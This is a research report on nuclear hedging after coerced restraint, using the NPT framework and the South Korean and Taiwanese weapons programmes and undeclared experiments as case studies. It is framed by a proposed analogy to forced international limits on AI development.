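# Nuclear hedging after coerced restraint, and whether forced limits on AI would leave states ready to break out

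## What nuclear hedging is and what counts as coerced restraint

Nuclear hedging means keeping the ability to build nuclear weapons quickly without building any. A hedging state runs plants that can make bomb material and keeps the engineers a weapons programme would need, usually while remaining in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several governments that analysts suspect of hedging had earlier stopped weapons work, or let inspectors in, because a stronger state threatened them with serious loss if they refused.

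The central question is whether pressure on states to limit their nuclear programs is connected to hedging. If states that give way under threat tend to keep some ability to build nuclear weapons, the threat may do little more than delay them. The same could happen if powerful states one day forced others to limit their work on artificial intelligence (AI). The nuclear cases come first, along with the physics, treaty law and definitions needed to understand them.

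### Two routes to the material

The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the material, and there are two ways to do that. One is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, nowadays mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. According to the analyst Fitzpatrick's book on the nuclear capacities of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, most power reactors need fuel enriched to about 3.5 per cent, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent. Specialists draw the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20 per cent.

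Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent comes at the bottom of the scale. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. If none of the seven is lost, the operators must remove 800 of the other atoms to reach 3.5 per cent, another 165 to reach 20 per cent, and only about 27 more to reach 90 per cent. A plant that makes reactor fuel can therefore make bomb uranium if its operators reconnect the centrifuges or feed the product through again. This is why Iran's announcement in February 2010 that it had reached 20 per cent alarmed foreign governments so much more than its earlier work at 5 per cent. Bowen and Moran (2014) describe the episode in *Iran's Nuclear Programme*.

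The other route uses plutonium, which forms inside any uranium-fuelled reactor as it operates. It stays in the used fuel until someone dissolves the fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. This step is the same whether the plutonium then goes back into reactors as fuel or into the core of a bomb.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which American officials and scientists wrote in 1946, already treated any country with a nuclear power plant on its soil as a possible bomb-maker, since it could seize the plant at any time. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, concludes from this that governments have to deter bomb-making because they cannot make it technically impossible.

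The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, uses a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a first bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. As the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the figure allows for losses in manufacture and differs from a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction. Analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group, think the IAEA's values are far too high. Their paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, repeats a proposal to cut them by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium threshold to around 1 kg.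 If they are right, a state can be much closer to its first weapon than the official unit indicates.

### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves open

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dates from 1968 and came into force in 1970. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, meaning those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and non-nuclear-weapon states. Four of the eleven articles in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), govern how close non-nuclear-weapon states may come to a bomb.

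Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. The treaty does not define "manufacture". Under Article III, these states accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that the material stays in peaceful use. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with the promises in Article II. Article X lets a member leave if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council and state what those events are.

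Suppose a government wants to be able to build a bomb within a few months without breaking any promise. It builds an enrichment plant, declares it to the IAEA and says that the product is for reactors. Inspectors account for all of the material. The plant produces more enriched uranium than the country's reactors use, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't cap the stockpile or the level of enrichment. Meanwhile, the country's engineers study high explosives and precision machining. If relations with its neighbours turn bad, the government can lawfully withdraw from the treaty with three months' notice, although other states may well punish it for leaving and it will have made separate promises to some of its suppliers.

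According to Bowen and Moran, the political scientist George Quester observed as early as 1972 that a state might let plutonium pile up first and put off any work on bomb design, so that its officials could honestly deny that such work was under way. Participants at a Washington workshop, summarised in Pilat's (2014) *Report of a Workshop on Nuclear Latency*, accepted that the NPT allows this kind of conduct. One of them argued that the treaty would never have won wide acceptance otherwise.

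Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, disputes part of this. He argues that Article IV gives nobody a "right" to enrich uranium, and that other governments made the problem worse by letting Iran claim one. Article IV mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing, but Article III allows members to supply non-nuclear-weapon states with equipment for producing "special fissionable material" (in practice, plutonium and enriched uranium) so long as safeguards apply to the material. That would be odd if the drafters meant to deny those states such plants. State practice also weighs against Ford's reading. *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, lists Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as non-nuclear states that enrich.

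Safeguards track nuclear material, and one participant in Pilat's workshop pointed out that the IAEA has only a limited mandate over weapons work that involves none, such as tests of explosive lenses with a dummy core. Safeguards are also less effective at finding what a state has not declared. Inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found a far larger weapons programme than outsiders had expected. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement that gives it more information and wider access to look for undeclared activity.

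### Latency and hedging

Nuclear latency means having much of the material, equipment and knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons without having built them. Eric Brewer, interviewed for Texas National Security Review's *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril* (2026), insists that latency is a matter of capability and treats it as a spectrum. Ford calls it the default condition of the nuclear age, since almost any reasonably advanced country could build a bomb if it truly wanted to.

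Latency is a spectrum, so counting latent states requires a threshold. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, set it at having an enrichment or reprocessing plant. They found that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, and that ten of them went on to build them. Even a single laboratory-scale plant meets this threshold, so the list includes Algeria and Romania as well as Japan. A stricter threshold would shorten the list but keep all ten countries that built bombs, so their share of the list would rise.

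Twenty-one countries had at least a foothold and stopped there. The count doesn't show how many stopped on purpose so that they could go further if they had to, which is the idea behind hedging. The standard definition comes from Levite's *Never Say Never Again*, a 2002 article on why so few states had armed. It describes hedging as a national strategy of keeping, or "at least appearing to maintain", a realistic way to get nuclear weapons fairly quickly, based on a domestic ability to produce them within several weeks to a few years. The strategy lies between pursuing the bomb and rolling a programme back.

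The words "appearing to maintain" mean that a bluff counts as hedging, because part of the value lies in what others believe. For example, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter by Fuhrmann, opens with a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warning in March 1977 that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had only some reactors and a small reprocessing facility outside Belgrade to back up the threat. The definition's time frame is also very loose. A state three weeks from a weapon and a state three years from one can both be hedging, though they give their neighbours very different amounts of warning.

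Bowen and Moran shortened the definition to "nuclear latency with intent". Because latency can also be an unintended by-product of a growing power industry, this report follows them and uses "hedging" only where a state keeps or builds latency on purpose, so that it could make a weapon fairly quickly if policy changed. Some specialists want a stricter test. One participant at the Washington workshop reserved the word for states that also do some work on the weapon itself, which would exclude most of the countries usually accused of hedging.

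### How to tell a hedge from an energy programme

A government that hedges will rarely admit it, so outsiders have to infer its intent from cost, secrecy, military involvement and, where they can get them, internal documents. Bowen and Moran developed most of these tests by studying Iran, which is still the best worked example. They also added two softer tests based on how leaders talk about the programme at home and how they defend it abroad.

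In April 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, according to Bowen and Moran (2015), *Living with nuclear hedging*. Russia supplied the fuel for its only power reactor, at Bushehr, and was also due to fuel the next ones, which were years off. An enrichment industry of that size made little economic sense. But governments also waste money on nuclear technology for reasons unrelated to bombs. Some want prestige. Others don't want to depend on foreign fuel, which is a reasonable worry when Russia holds more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, according to the RSIS commentary. An enrichment plant that loses money is therefore grounds for suspicion, but not strong evidence of a weapons motive.

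Secrecy is stronger evidence of military intent. An exiled Iranian opposition group, not the government, revealed the enrichment site at Natanz and the heavy-water site at Arak in 2002. Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment site, at Fordow, only in 2009, when Western intelligence agencies already knew of it. Buyers for the Arak project used front companies in Turkey and false paperwork to get German valves. But because the NPT lets members hedge openly, a hidden plant suggests that its owner may have wanted the bomb itself, not just the option to build one. Of the 31 latent countries, 21 built at least one plant in secret, and all 21 arguably had a dedicated weapons programme at some point.

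Military involvement has the same weakness, and it also does not always mean that a programme has a military purpose. The IAEA gathered evidence that Iranian defence companies had made centrifuge parts, and that Iranian engineers had tested a type of hemispherical explosive system that could be used in a bomb. The explosive work is hard to explain as part of a programme to generate electricity. The involvement of defence companies or military personnel is weaker evidence on its own. Brazil's navy runs that country's fuel-cycle programme, and a participant at the Washington workshop argued that a programme can be run by the military without having a military purpose.

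Internal documents are the best evidence because they record what officials thought they were doing, but even they can fall short of proving hedging. Japan's government secretly studied the weapons option after China acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s, and its Defense Agency did so again in 1995. Bowen and Moran note that both studies favoured relying on American protection. The studies prove that officials considered a bomb, but not that anyone kept a plant running for the sake of one. Such documents also tend to surface decades late, so firm findings of hedging usually come from historians.

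A state may not even have a single intention behind its nuclear programme. Bowen and Moran concluded that Iran was hedging as much "by default" as "by design", because its factions agreed on little besides nuclear progress and could all support a programme that stopped short of the bomb. Levite, who gave the concept of hedging its standard form, later argued in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019) that intelligence estimates and academic studies alike had been alarmist, and had read a wish for the bomb into programmes where little or none existed. Analysts can easily make a similar mistake by treating every enrichment programme as a hedge.

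### Joining, stopping and letting inspectors in

In this report, restraint is coerced when a state stops weapons work, joins a treaty or accepts checks mainly because another state used force or threatened to withdraw protection, trade, finance or fuel. It is voluntary when the state acts mainly for its own reasons and no such threat is decisive. Both definitions need the word "mainly" because restraint is rarely free of outside influence. Levite's 2002 article credits the scarcity of nuclear weapons chiefly to a political climate that the United States created, so very few governments gave up the bomb wholly uninfluenced by American wishes. Ford similarly argues that during the Cold War each superpower had the motive and the tools to hold back the latent states in its own alliance.

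People who say that a country "was forced to give up the bomb" may mean any of three things, and what the country keeps differs in each case. A state forced to join the NPT can keep all its plants if it declares them. A state forced to stop a programme loses a reactor, a reprocessing plant or a purchase contract, but keeps its engineers and its reasons for wanting a weapon. A state forced to accept inspection may keep both its plants and its people, but can no longer use them unobserved.

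Most of the cases in this report involve outside powers stopping a nuclear programme or pressing for inspections. Fitzpatrick writes that the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan pursued enrichment and reprocessing for non-peaceful purposes until Washington stopped them. Iraq's programme was ended by war in 1991 and the inspections that followed. Brazil has refused to accept wider inspection despite pressure to do so. Pressure to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty plays a smaller part. The clearest example is South Korea, which ratified in 1975 while also under pressure to stop its programme. Japan, which signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976, fits least well. It had no post-war weapons programme to halt, and it is debatable how far outsiders pushed it at all. We can therefore learn a fair amount from these cases about what happens when a powerful state shuts down a programme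 or sends in inspectors, but much less about whether forcing a reluctant state to sign a treaty turns it into a hedger.

### The residue claim

The residue claim, which this report tests, is that coerced restraint leaves behind more hedging than voluntary renunciation does. The obvious argument for it is that a threat deters a government from building a bomb without removing its reasons for wanting one. If that government still fears its neighbour and has now learned that its protector will bully it, it has more reason than before to keep the means to build one later, unlike a government that decided for itself that it was safer without the bomb.

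There is also a decent argument that coerced restraint leaves a state with less latency than voluntary restraint does. A state that applies pressure can target latency directly by insisting that the plants close and the material leave the country. Nobody makes such demands of a state that gives up the bomb unprompted, and it may keep its whole nuclear industry. Germany and the Netherlands can both make bomb material today, and Fuhrmann (2026) notes in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* that few if any foreign observers suspect either of running a weapons programme.

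The clearest evidence against the residue claim would be that states which renounced the bomb freely kept as much enrichment, reprocessing and expertise as the coerced ones, and showed as much sign of intent. Sweden may be such a case, since Levite used it as an example of hedging. Other evidence against the claim would be that coerced states let their capacity decay once the pressure eased, or that their own documents supported an ordinary commercial explanation for what they kept.

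Powerful states put pressure on governments that already have nuclear programmes, and those governments have the most capability to keep. Coerced states could therefore show more latency than others even if coercion had no effect on them. The claim that coercion leads to hedging holds only if these states hedge more than one would expect from their earlier programmes and the threats around them.

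## South Korea's halted weapons programme and its undeclared experiments

South Korea had a weapons programme and a dangerous neighbour before the United States put any pressure on it, so we cannot simply blame its later nuclear conduct on that pressure. We also know Seoul's intentions in the 1970s mostly through what American diplomats and spies believed them to be. Burr (2017) published many of the American cables and memos from the dispute in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, but Korean records of the president's own decisions may no longer exist. According to the Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History*, many papers of the two research bodies that worked on the programme probably went missing after poor storage.

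### The 890 Project

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea from the early 1960s, relied on American troops to deter North Korea. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an Army division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country, and the division left in 1971. Park objected strongly. South Korean soldiers were fighting on the American side in Vietnam, and he thought Washington had reacted too cautiously to North Korean attacks, including a commando raid on his official residence, the Blue House, in January 1968. Burr, following the historian Se Young Jang, treats the withdrawal as a major reason why Park started a secret weapons programme, the 890 Project.

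In *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Hayes and Moon (2011) reconstruct the project largely from a CIA study of June 1978. One physicist, helped by an explosives technician, had worked on a bomb design since 1972 at the Agency for Defense Development, the defence ministry's research arm. Park authorised a proper design effort in December 1974, and by mid-1975 about fifty scientists and technicians were working on the warhead. They made little progress, which the CIA blamed on squabbling and technical incompetence. The missile team grew to more than 250 people, and the CIA called the programme's focus on missiles obsessive.

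The project also needed plutonium, and Park's officials tried to buy foreign technology for making it. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) traces these attempts. In January 1972 the officials approached American and Japanese companies about reprocessing technology, but Washington objected. In May they turned to France, which was outside the NPT. On 12 April 1975 they signed a contract with the French firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a reprocessing plant. They also wanted a Canadian research reactor of the type that had made the plutonium for India's nuclear test in May 1974. Canada broke off those talks after the test, at American request.

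It is not certain that Park meant to build bombs. According to a report that reached Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in late 1974, Park had told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build them by 1977. But the CIA concluded in 1978 that he had approved only developing the capacity to build them, as a precaution. American officials were already arguing about this when *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), a memo to Kissinger, recorded one State Department bureau's view that Seoul might be developing a capability to activate later and might not yet have decided on a weapon. If so, South Korea was hedging before any foreign government threatened it, and American pressure could not explain why the hedge began, though it could explain what was left of it afterwards.

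### Pressure from three suppliers

Canada had the first real success when it made ratification of the NPT a condition of selling South Korea a CANDU, a power reactor that runs on natural uranium. The treaty had been waiting for the National Assembly's approval since 1968, and South Korea's intelligence service and defence ministry both opposed it. South Korea ratified it in April 1975, while the sale was still being negotiated. Canadian diplomats told the American embassy that Park had agreed "largely because of Canadian pressure". They had some reason to exaggerate their influence, but the timing supports their claim.

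South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the same month that it contracted for a plant to separate plutonium. This was lawful, and Burr thinks Park may have expected to move quietly towards a weapon while remaining a member. Ratification gave Park slightly more leverage, because some American officials doubted how far they could fairly press an NPT member to abandon a small plant with a plausible civilian use.

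The CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975), an inter-agency study finished that January, put South Korea's first device at least ten years away. The country's reactors were under safeguards, and its research institute had only eight staff with doctorates in physics or nuclear engineering. But the French plant would have supplied plutonium, the most difficult ingredient. In October 1975 Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, told the South Korean ambassador that the plant could separate 20 kg of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted running. That is two and a half significant quantities of 8 kg each, the first of which would take about five months. The ambassador had been arguing that the plant was too small to matter for weapons, and he admitted that the point was "devastating".

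Washington's main threat was financial. In the late summer of 1975 Ambassador Richard Sneider asked Seoul to cancel the French contract. He warned that if the plant went ahead, Congress would refuse a planned $249 million loan from the American Export-Import Bank for Kori-2, the country's second power reactor. Saint-Gobain had spent only about $4 million on the French project, according to *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memo to Kissinger from Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council. The United States also claimed a veto over reprocessing any fuel from American-supplied reactors. Seoul accepted that claim, which left it with much less fuel to put through the French plant.

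Even so, South Korea refused in September, and again in October, to cancel the plant. Its ministers said the plant was for study and offered to let American inspectors in. They also asked why Washington had not objected to Japan, which was buying a much larger French plant and had not yet joined the NPT. American officials replied that Japan's plans were older and its nuclear industry far bigger. Sneider answered more bluntly that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. This was a serious strategic argument, but it meant South Korea could do nothing to earn equal treatment. Sneider had already warned his superiors that the difference "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

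By November each government suspected the other of bluffing. Habib and Lord proposed to warn Seoul outright that it would lose the loan and might lose future nuclear cooperation. Their plan excluded threats to the security relationship, but it included telling Seoul that cancellation was very important for relations as a whole. A government that depended on American troops could easily have taken that as a threat. Later warnings were blunter. According to Hayes and Moon, senior American officials told Park's cabinet that the weapons programme endangered the alliance, and in early 1976 the American military threatened to cut off support for the country's nuclear power programme.

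Seoul cancelled the French contract in January 1976. Yoon (2008), in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons*, reported that South Korea's diplomatic files attribute the decision to strong American opposition. Choi and Lee think France played a larger part than that account suggests. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and computers, and he delayed approval of the plant in the last weeks of 1975. South Korea gave up once its officials realised that France would not honour the contract. Choi and Lee also argue that Park had been using the contract to extract security guarantees and technical help from Washington. If so, he may have wanted the plant less than he appeared to.

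Park did not suspend the 890 Project itself until December 1976, and threats were only part of the reason. The CIA thought that he was willing to stop partly because his weapons researchers had performed badly and he had no immediate need for a bomb. Hayes and Moon give most weight to American reassurance. After North Korean soldiers killed two American soldiers at Panmunjom, on the border, in August 1976, Washington sent warships and bombers, a larger show of force than Park had expected. South Korea's decision on the French plant is a good example of coerced restraint, but its decision on the bomb is a weaker one because Washington was protecting Park as well as threatening him.

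### What survived the cancellation

In mid-1975 Lodal and Elliott told Kissinger they were pessimistic about the longer term. Even if Seoul gave up the plant, they wrote, its basic reasons for wanting nuclear weapons would remain. We can check that prediction against the CIA's study of June 1978, which Hayes and Moon quote at length.

The analysts found no evidence that South Korea was currently designing or building a bomb, had a stockpile of fissile material, or was trying to acquire a reprocessing plant or an enrichment capability. Mostly people and skills remained. The bomb designers had moved to work on high explosives, which would be useful if a nuclear programme ever resumed. The missile engineers had resumed work in September 1977 and began test-firing a modified American missile in April 1978. South Korea had also bought lasers, which the CIA thought suggested the start of a limited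 uranium enrichment programme. That is hard to reconcile with the finding on enrichment, though perhaps the analysts thought the purchase too small to count.

Some of this was deliberate hedging, and the evidence of intent is unusually direct. According to the analysts, nuclear researchers believed they should continue certain work to keep the weapons option open, even as they yielded to American wishes. Their institutes had defended the earlier work in similar terms, as a hedge against an uncertain future, and argued that such a hedge would only become more expensive. Not all senior officials supported the research, but they tolerated it because it preserved the option without committing them to a bomb.

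It was a weak hedge, however. Pressure from Washington had stopped other countries from selling South Korea a reprocessing plant, the part of the programme that would have saved the most time, so its engineers would have had to build one themselves. The United States and Canada could both veto the reprocessing of fuel they had supplied, and inspectors would probably have noticed if any went missing.

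It is also unclear whether pressure caused the hedging that remained. In January 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered the withdrawal of the 2nd Infantry Division and American nuclear weapons from South Korea. The missile work resumed eight months later. A government that feared losing its protector would probably have kept open the option of building nuclear weapons, even without threats over the French plant.

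General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in 1980, badly wanted the Reagan administration's support. In 1981 he cut back the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), the civilian body that had sought reprocessing technology, and scrapped what was left of the weapons and missile programmes. This ended the hedge as official policy, but that July KAERI scientists put uranium into a research reactor, and the following spring they tried to extract plutonium from the uranium.

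### The experiments of 1979 to 2000

Seoul did not tell the IAEA about this work until 2004. South Korea's Additional Protocol came into force that February, giving the government 180 days to submit a much fuller account of its nuclear work. Kang, Suzuki and Hayes explain in *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (2004) that KAERI doubted it could keep its enrichment work secret once the protocol allowed inspectors to take environmental samples. KAERI admitted the work to the science ministry in June, and the government told the IAEA in August. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports the inspectors' findings on four kinds of undeclared activity.

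Between 1979 and 1981 KAERI scientists tried to enrich uranium by a chemical method to see whether it could produce the 3 per cent material that power reactors use. They started with 700 g of uranium oxide powder, made a very small quantity at 0.72 per cent, barely different from natural uranium, and then stopped.

The plutonium experiment looks worse. Scientists irradiated about 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, for 82 days in the second half of 1981. They dissolved it in April and May 1982 and tried to separate the plutonium. South Korea then filed two false records. An inventory list dated 31 May 1982 showed the already dissolved uranium as still in the reactor, and in September 1983 the authorities wrote it off as never irradiated. IAEA inspectors found suspicious particles at the site in 1997 and began asking about them in 1999. South Korea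 did not admit to the experiment until March 2004.

KAERI also made about 154 kg of natural uranium metal in the 1980s, and a small part of it later went into the enrichment experiments. The government left some of this work out of its August 2004 declaration, and inspectors uncovered it. They could not confirm the amount of metal produced because South Korea had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

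The laser experiments attracted the most attention. About fourteen KAERI scientists took part in at least ten experiments with uranium between 1993 and 2000. In early 2000 they produced 200 mg of uranium enriched to an average of 10.2 per cent and a peak of 77 per cent. The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It admitted inspectors in March 2004 but did not let them take samples, and it still insisted that the laser enrichment research involved no nuclear material.

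These experiments produced almost nothing that South Korea could have used in a bomb. The uranium the scientists dissolved in 1982 contained about 0.7 g of plutonium, roughly 1/11,000 of the 8 kg significant quantity. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past* gives 0.7 g as the amount they separated, but the IAEA's report gives it as the amount that formed in the uranium. Seoul estimated that the separated solution held less than 40 mg, under 1/200,000 of a significant quantity. The laser product contained about 20 mg of uranium-235, against a significant quantity of 25 kg. In one year, the French plant could have separated nearly 30,000 times as much plutonium as the 1982 uranium contained.

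We can infer from the small amounts involved that South Korea was not secretly accumulating material for a weapon. But a scientist can learn a good deal about separating plutonium or enriching uranium from a very small sample, so we can't rule out that somebody wanted the country to retain the skill.

### State policy, curiosity or bad bookkeeping

The most worrying explanation is that the government was hedging. The scientists had worked on both routes to bomb material and enriched some uranium far beyond the level power reactors need. In *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard*, published at Global Issues, the journalist Gareth Porter quotes the analyst David Albright's conclusion that "someone wanted to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons". A diplomatic source in Vienna told the Arms Control Association that higher officials probably knew, given the number of government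 scientists, the expensive equipment and the earlier attempts to deceive inspectors. KAERI had also been working on laser separation since the 1970s.

Still, if the experiments were state policy, the state pursued it half-heartedly. The IAEA's preliminary view was that only one plutonium experiment had taken place at the site. The laser team dismantled its enrichment equipment after a few runs, although it reused some parts for other work. Seoul could have gained at most some technical insurance, because a capability hidden from both its ally and its enemy gave it no bargaining power.

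Seoul said that the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge and that only KAERI's president had authorised the laser experiments. Kang and colleagues, who wrote before the IAEA had finished its investigation, largely accepted this. They wrote that the team had built its lasers to separate gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and that KAERI hid the uranium work from its own ministry because it thought the amounts were too small for anyone to notice.

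This explains the tiny scale of the work better than a state hedge does, but it explains the refused visits less well. The government turned the inspectors away, though it may have relied on KAERI's assurances. KAERI's president, Chang In-soon, was also an unreliable source. He told *The Washington Post* on 8 September 2004 that none of the uranium had been enriched much above the average level, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*. His government had told the IAEA about the 77 per cent peak two weeks earlier.

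Poor reporting also explains some of the record. Kang and colleagues suggested that South Korea might be regulating its nuclear establishment as badly as its financial sector. The chemical experiment fits that explanation fairly well. The scientists' goal was reactor fuel, and Seoul said that the uranium they used was already under safeguards, so the failure was not reporting what they did with it. Carelessness is a much less plausible explanation for why somebody listed dissolved reactor material as unirradiated.

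The most likely explanation for the four activities is that interest in the forbidden technology survived inside KAERI after the government had lost most of its own, and that officials either did not ask or did not want to know. The evidence is too weak to treat them as a single plot. Kim Chul, who led the reprocessing project in the 1970s, kept its blueprints in his study and still thought that South Korea should own the technology, according to Time's *Radioactive Slips*. *South Korea's Flirtation with Nuclear Latency* (Kim, 2025) describes how that opinion has since become more respectable. People like Kim Chul and the rule-breakers at the laboratory did not amount to a national strategy, but they could have made a later decision to hedge easier to carry out. South Korea might have had such people even if it had given up the bomb freely, so their survival only modestly supports the residue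 claim.

### Why the Board did not refer the case

The IAEA's statute requires its Board of Governors to report a state to the UN Security Council once it finds that state in "non-compliance" with its safeguards obligations. The Board avoided that duty in South Korea's case by not making the finding. In its conclusion of 26 November 2004, the Board described South Korea's failure to report the experiments as a "serious concern" (IAEA 2004). It added that the quantities of nuclear material were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was co-operating and had an Additional Protocol in force.

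In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argues that the Board was wrong not to refer South Korea to the Security Council. In his view, failure to declare nuclear material and activities must count as non-compliance if it is prolonged or involves deliberate concealment. South Korea's conduct met both conditions. He believes that political considerations at least partly influenced the decision, and that it set an unfortunate precedent. A referral need not have led to punishment. Earlier in 2004 the Board had reported Libya "for information purposes only", and the Security Council responded by welcoming Libya's co-operation. Wolfsthal (2004) had made a similar case in *Seoul Should Not Fear the United Nations Security Council*, published days before the Board's decision. He argued that South Korea could use a referral to show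 North Korea how to resolve suspicions about its own programme.

Seoul lobbied against referral to the UN Security Council, according to Dawn's *Seoul urges UN not to report it to council*. Washington was initially tempted to support a referral. A Western diplomat quoted in The Vindicator's *South Korea produced uranium* thought the United States might push for one as a precedent for action against Iran. But in mid-November Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and there was no longer any immediate prospect of referring its case to the Council. By Porter's account, Secretary of State Colin Powell then told the South Koreans that the United States would accept their explanation.

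Porter calls the outcome a double standard. He argues that South Korea had admitted to the same kinds of violation as Iran and had enriched uranium to a far higher level than Iran had at that time. Yet the IAEA repeated Seoul's claim that the government had not known about the experiments, without comment, while it prepared for a long investigation of Iran. Goldschmidt notes that the IAEA's director general had written that Iran and Libya breached their obligation to comply, but wrote only that South Korea had "failed to report" its activities.

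The charge is partly fair. South Korea benefited from gentler language and a powerful ally. But Porter gives too little weight to scale, since Iran was building an enrichment industry and South Korea had dismantled a laboratory experiment. The Board had not referred Iran by November 2004 either. It had held back a year earlier because Iran promised to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, and it did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. By 2007 the IAEA said it had clarified all issues about South Korea's past undeclared activities. Iran, meanwhile, was arguing that its referral had no legal basis and contradicted the IAEA's practice, and the Board's handling of South Korea had made that argument easier to defend.

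## Taiwan's covert work between the 1976 promise and the 1988 shutdown

In November 1972, American intelligence analysts concluded that Taiwan would keep its nuclear weapons option open but would probably not test or stockpile bombs. That forecast held up well for the next fifteen years. President Nixon had visited Beijing that February, and the Nationalist government on Taiwan, which had lost mainland China to the Communists in 1949, had begun to doubt how long American support would last. It wanted to deter a Chinese attack, but it also depended on the United States, and the analysts thought it would hesitate for a long time before risking that relationship. Burr (2007) published the estimate, along with many of the cables that followed it, in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*.

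If the analysts were right, Taiwan, like South Korea, was already hedging before Washington put serious pressure on it, so its history is more useful for learning what happens after such pressure. Taiwan's leaders promised three times in three years to stop weapons work, but in the 1980s that work went much further than anything South Korean scientists did after their country's halt.

### The reactor and the institute

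China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made President Chiang Kai-shek fear that a single attack could wipe Taiwan out, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*. Burr (1999) writes in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* that in June 1966 a Taiwanese historian with friends in the security bureaucracy told the American embassy that Chiang was personally driving a weapons project, run by the military's Chungshan institute. Burr also writes that Chiang's science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, talked him out of an early plan to buy a reactor from Siemens, arguing that the weapons scheme cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with Washington.

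Wu only delayed the programme. In 1968 the government set up the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), whose main responsibility at the time was nuclear weapons development, according to FAS's *Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER)*. The next year Canada sold INER a 40-megawatt research reactor, the same model as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. The reactor began running in April 1973 under IAEA safeguards. The American analysts estimated that it could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, though they did not expect Taiwan to have a deliverable weapon before 1978.

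Taiwan also needed to extract the plutonium from the used fuel. It tried to buy reprocessing technology from the United States, then from France, and then from Uhde, a West German firm. Uhde backed out in February 1973 under pressure from the West German foreign ministry, and Taiwan's foreign minister promptly told the American ambassador that his government had decided not to buy a plant.

In March an official of Taiwan's atomic energy body, Victor Cheng, told the Americans about a laboratory-scale reprocessing facility being built next to the Chungshan institute. The State Department's cable on the meeting, *ROC Nuclear Research* (1973), gives the planned output as 300 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate Taiwan would have needed about 27 years to separate one significant quantity, but its chemists would have learned how to separate plutonium much sooner. The government kept the laboratory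 and gave up a purchase that the supplier had already cancelled.

### Three promises in three years

In the summer of 1976, American embassies in Europe picked up signs that Taiwan was negotiating for a reprocessing plant. The head of IAEA safeguards, Rudolf Rometsch, inspected the research reactor and nearby buildings and left worried about secret reprocessing at INER. By September, the State Department believed it had conclusive evidence that INER was secretly trying to acquire the technology. US Ambassador Leonard Unger formally protested, and on 12 September Taiwan's government replied in a note that it would not engage in "any activities relating to reprocessing" from then on.

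Chiang Ching-kuo, the premier, had taken over from his father the year before. He tried at first to stay vague with Unger, then gave the specific assurances Unger wanted. A few days later, he and his cabinet publicly declared that Taiwan did not intend to develop nuclear weapons or obtain reprocessing technology.

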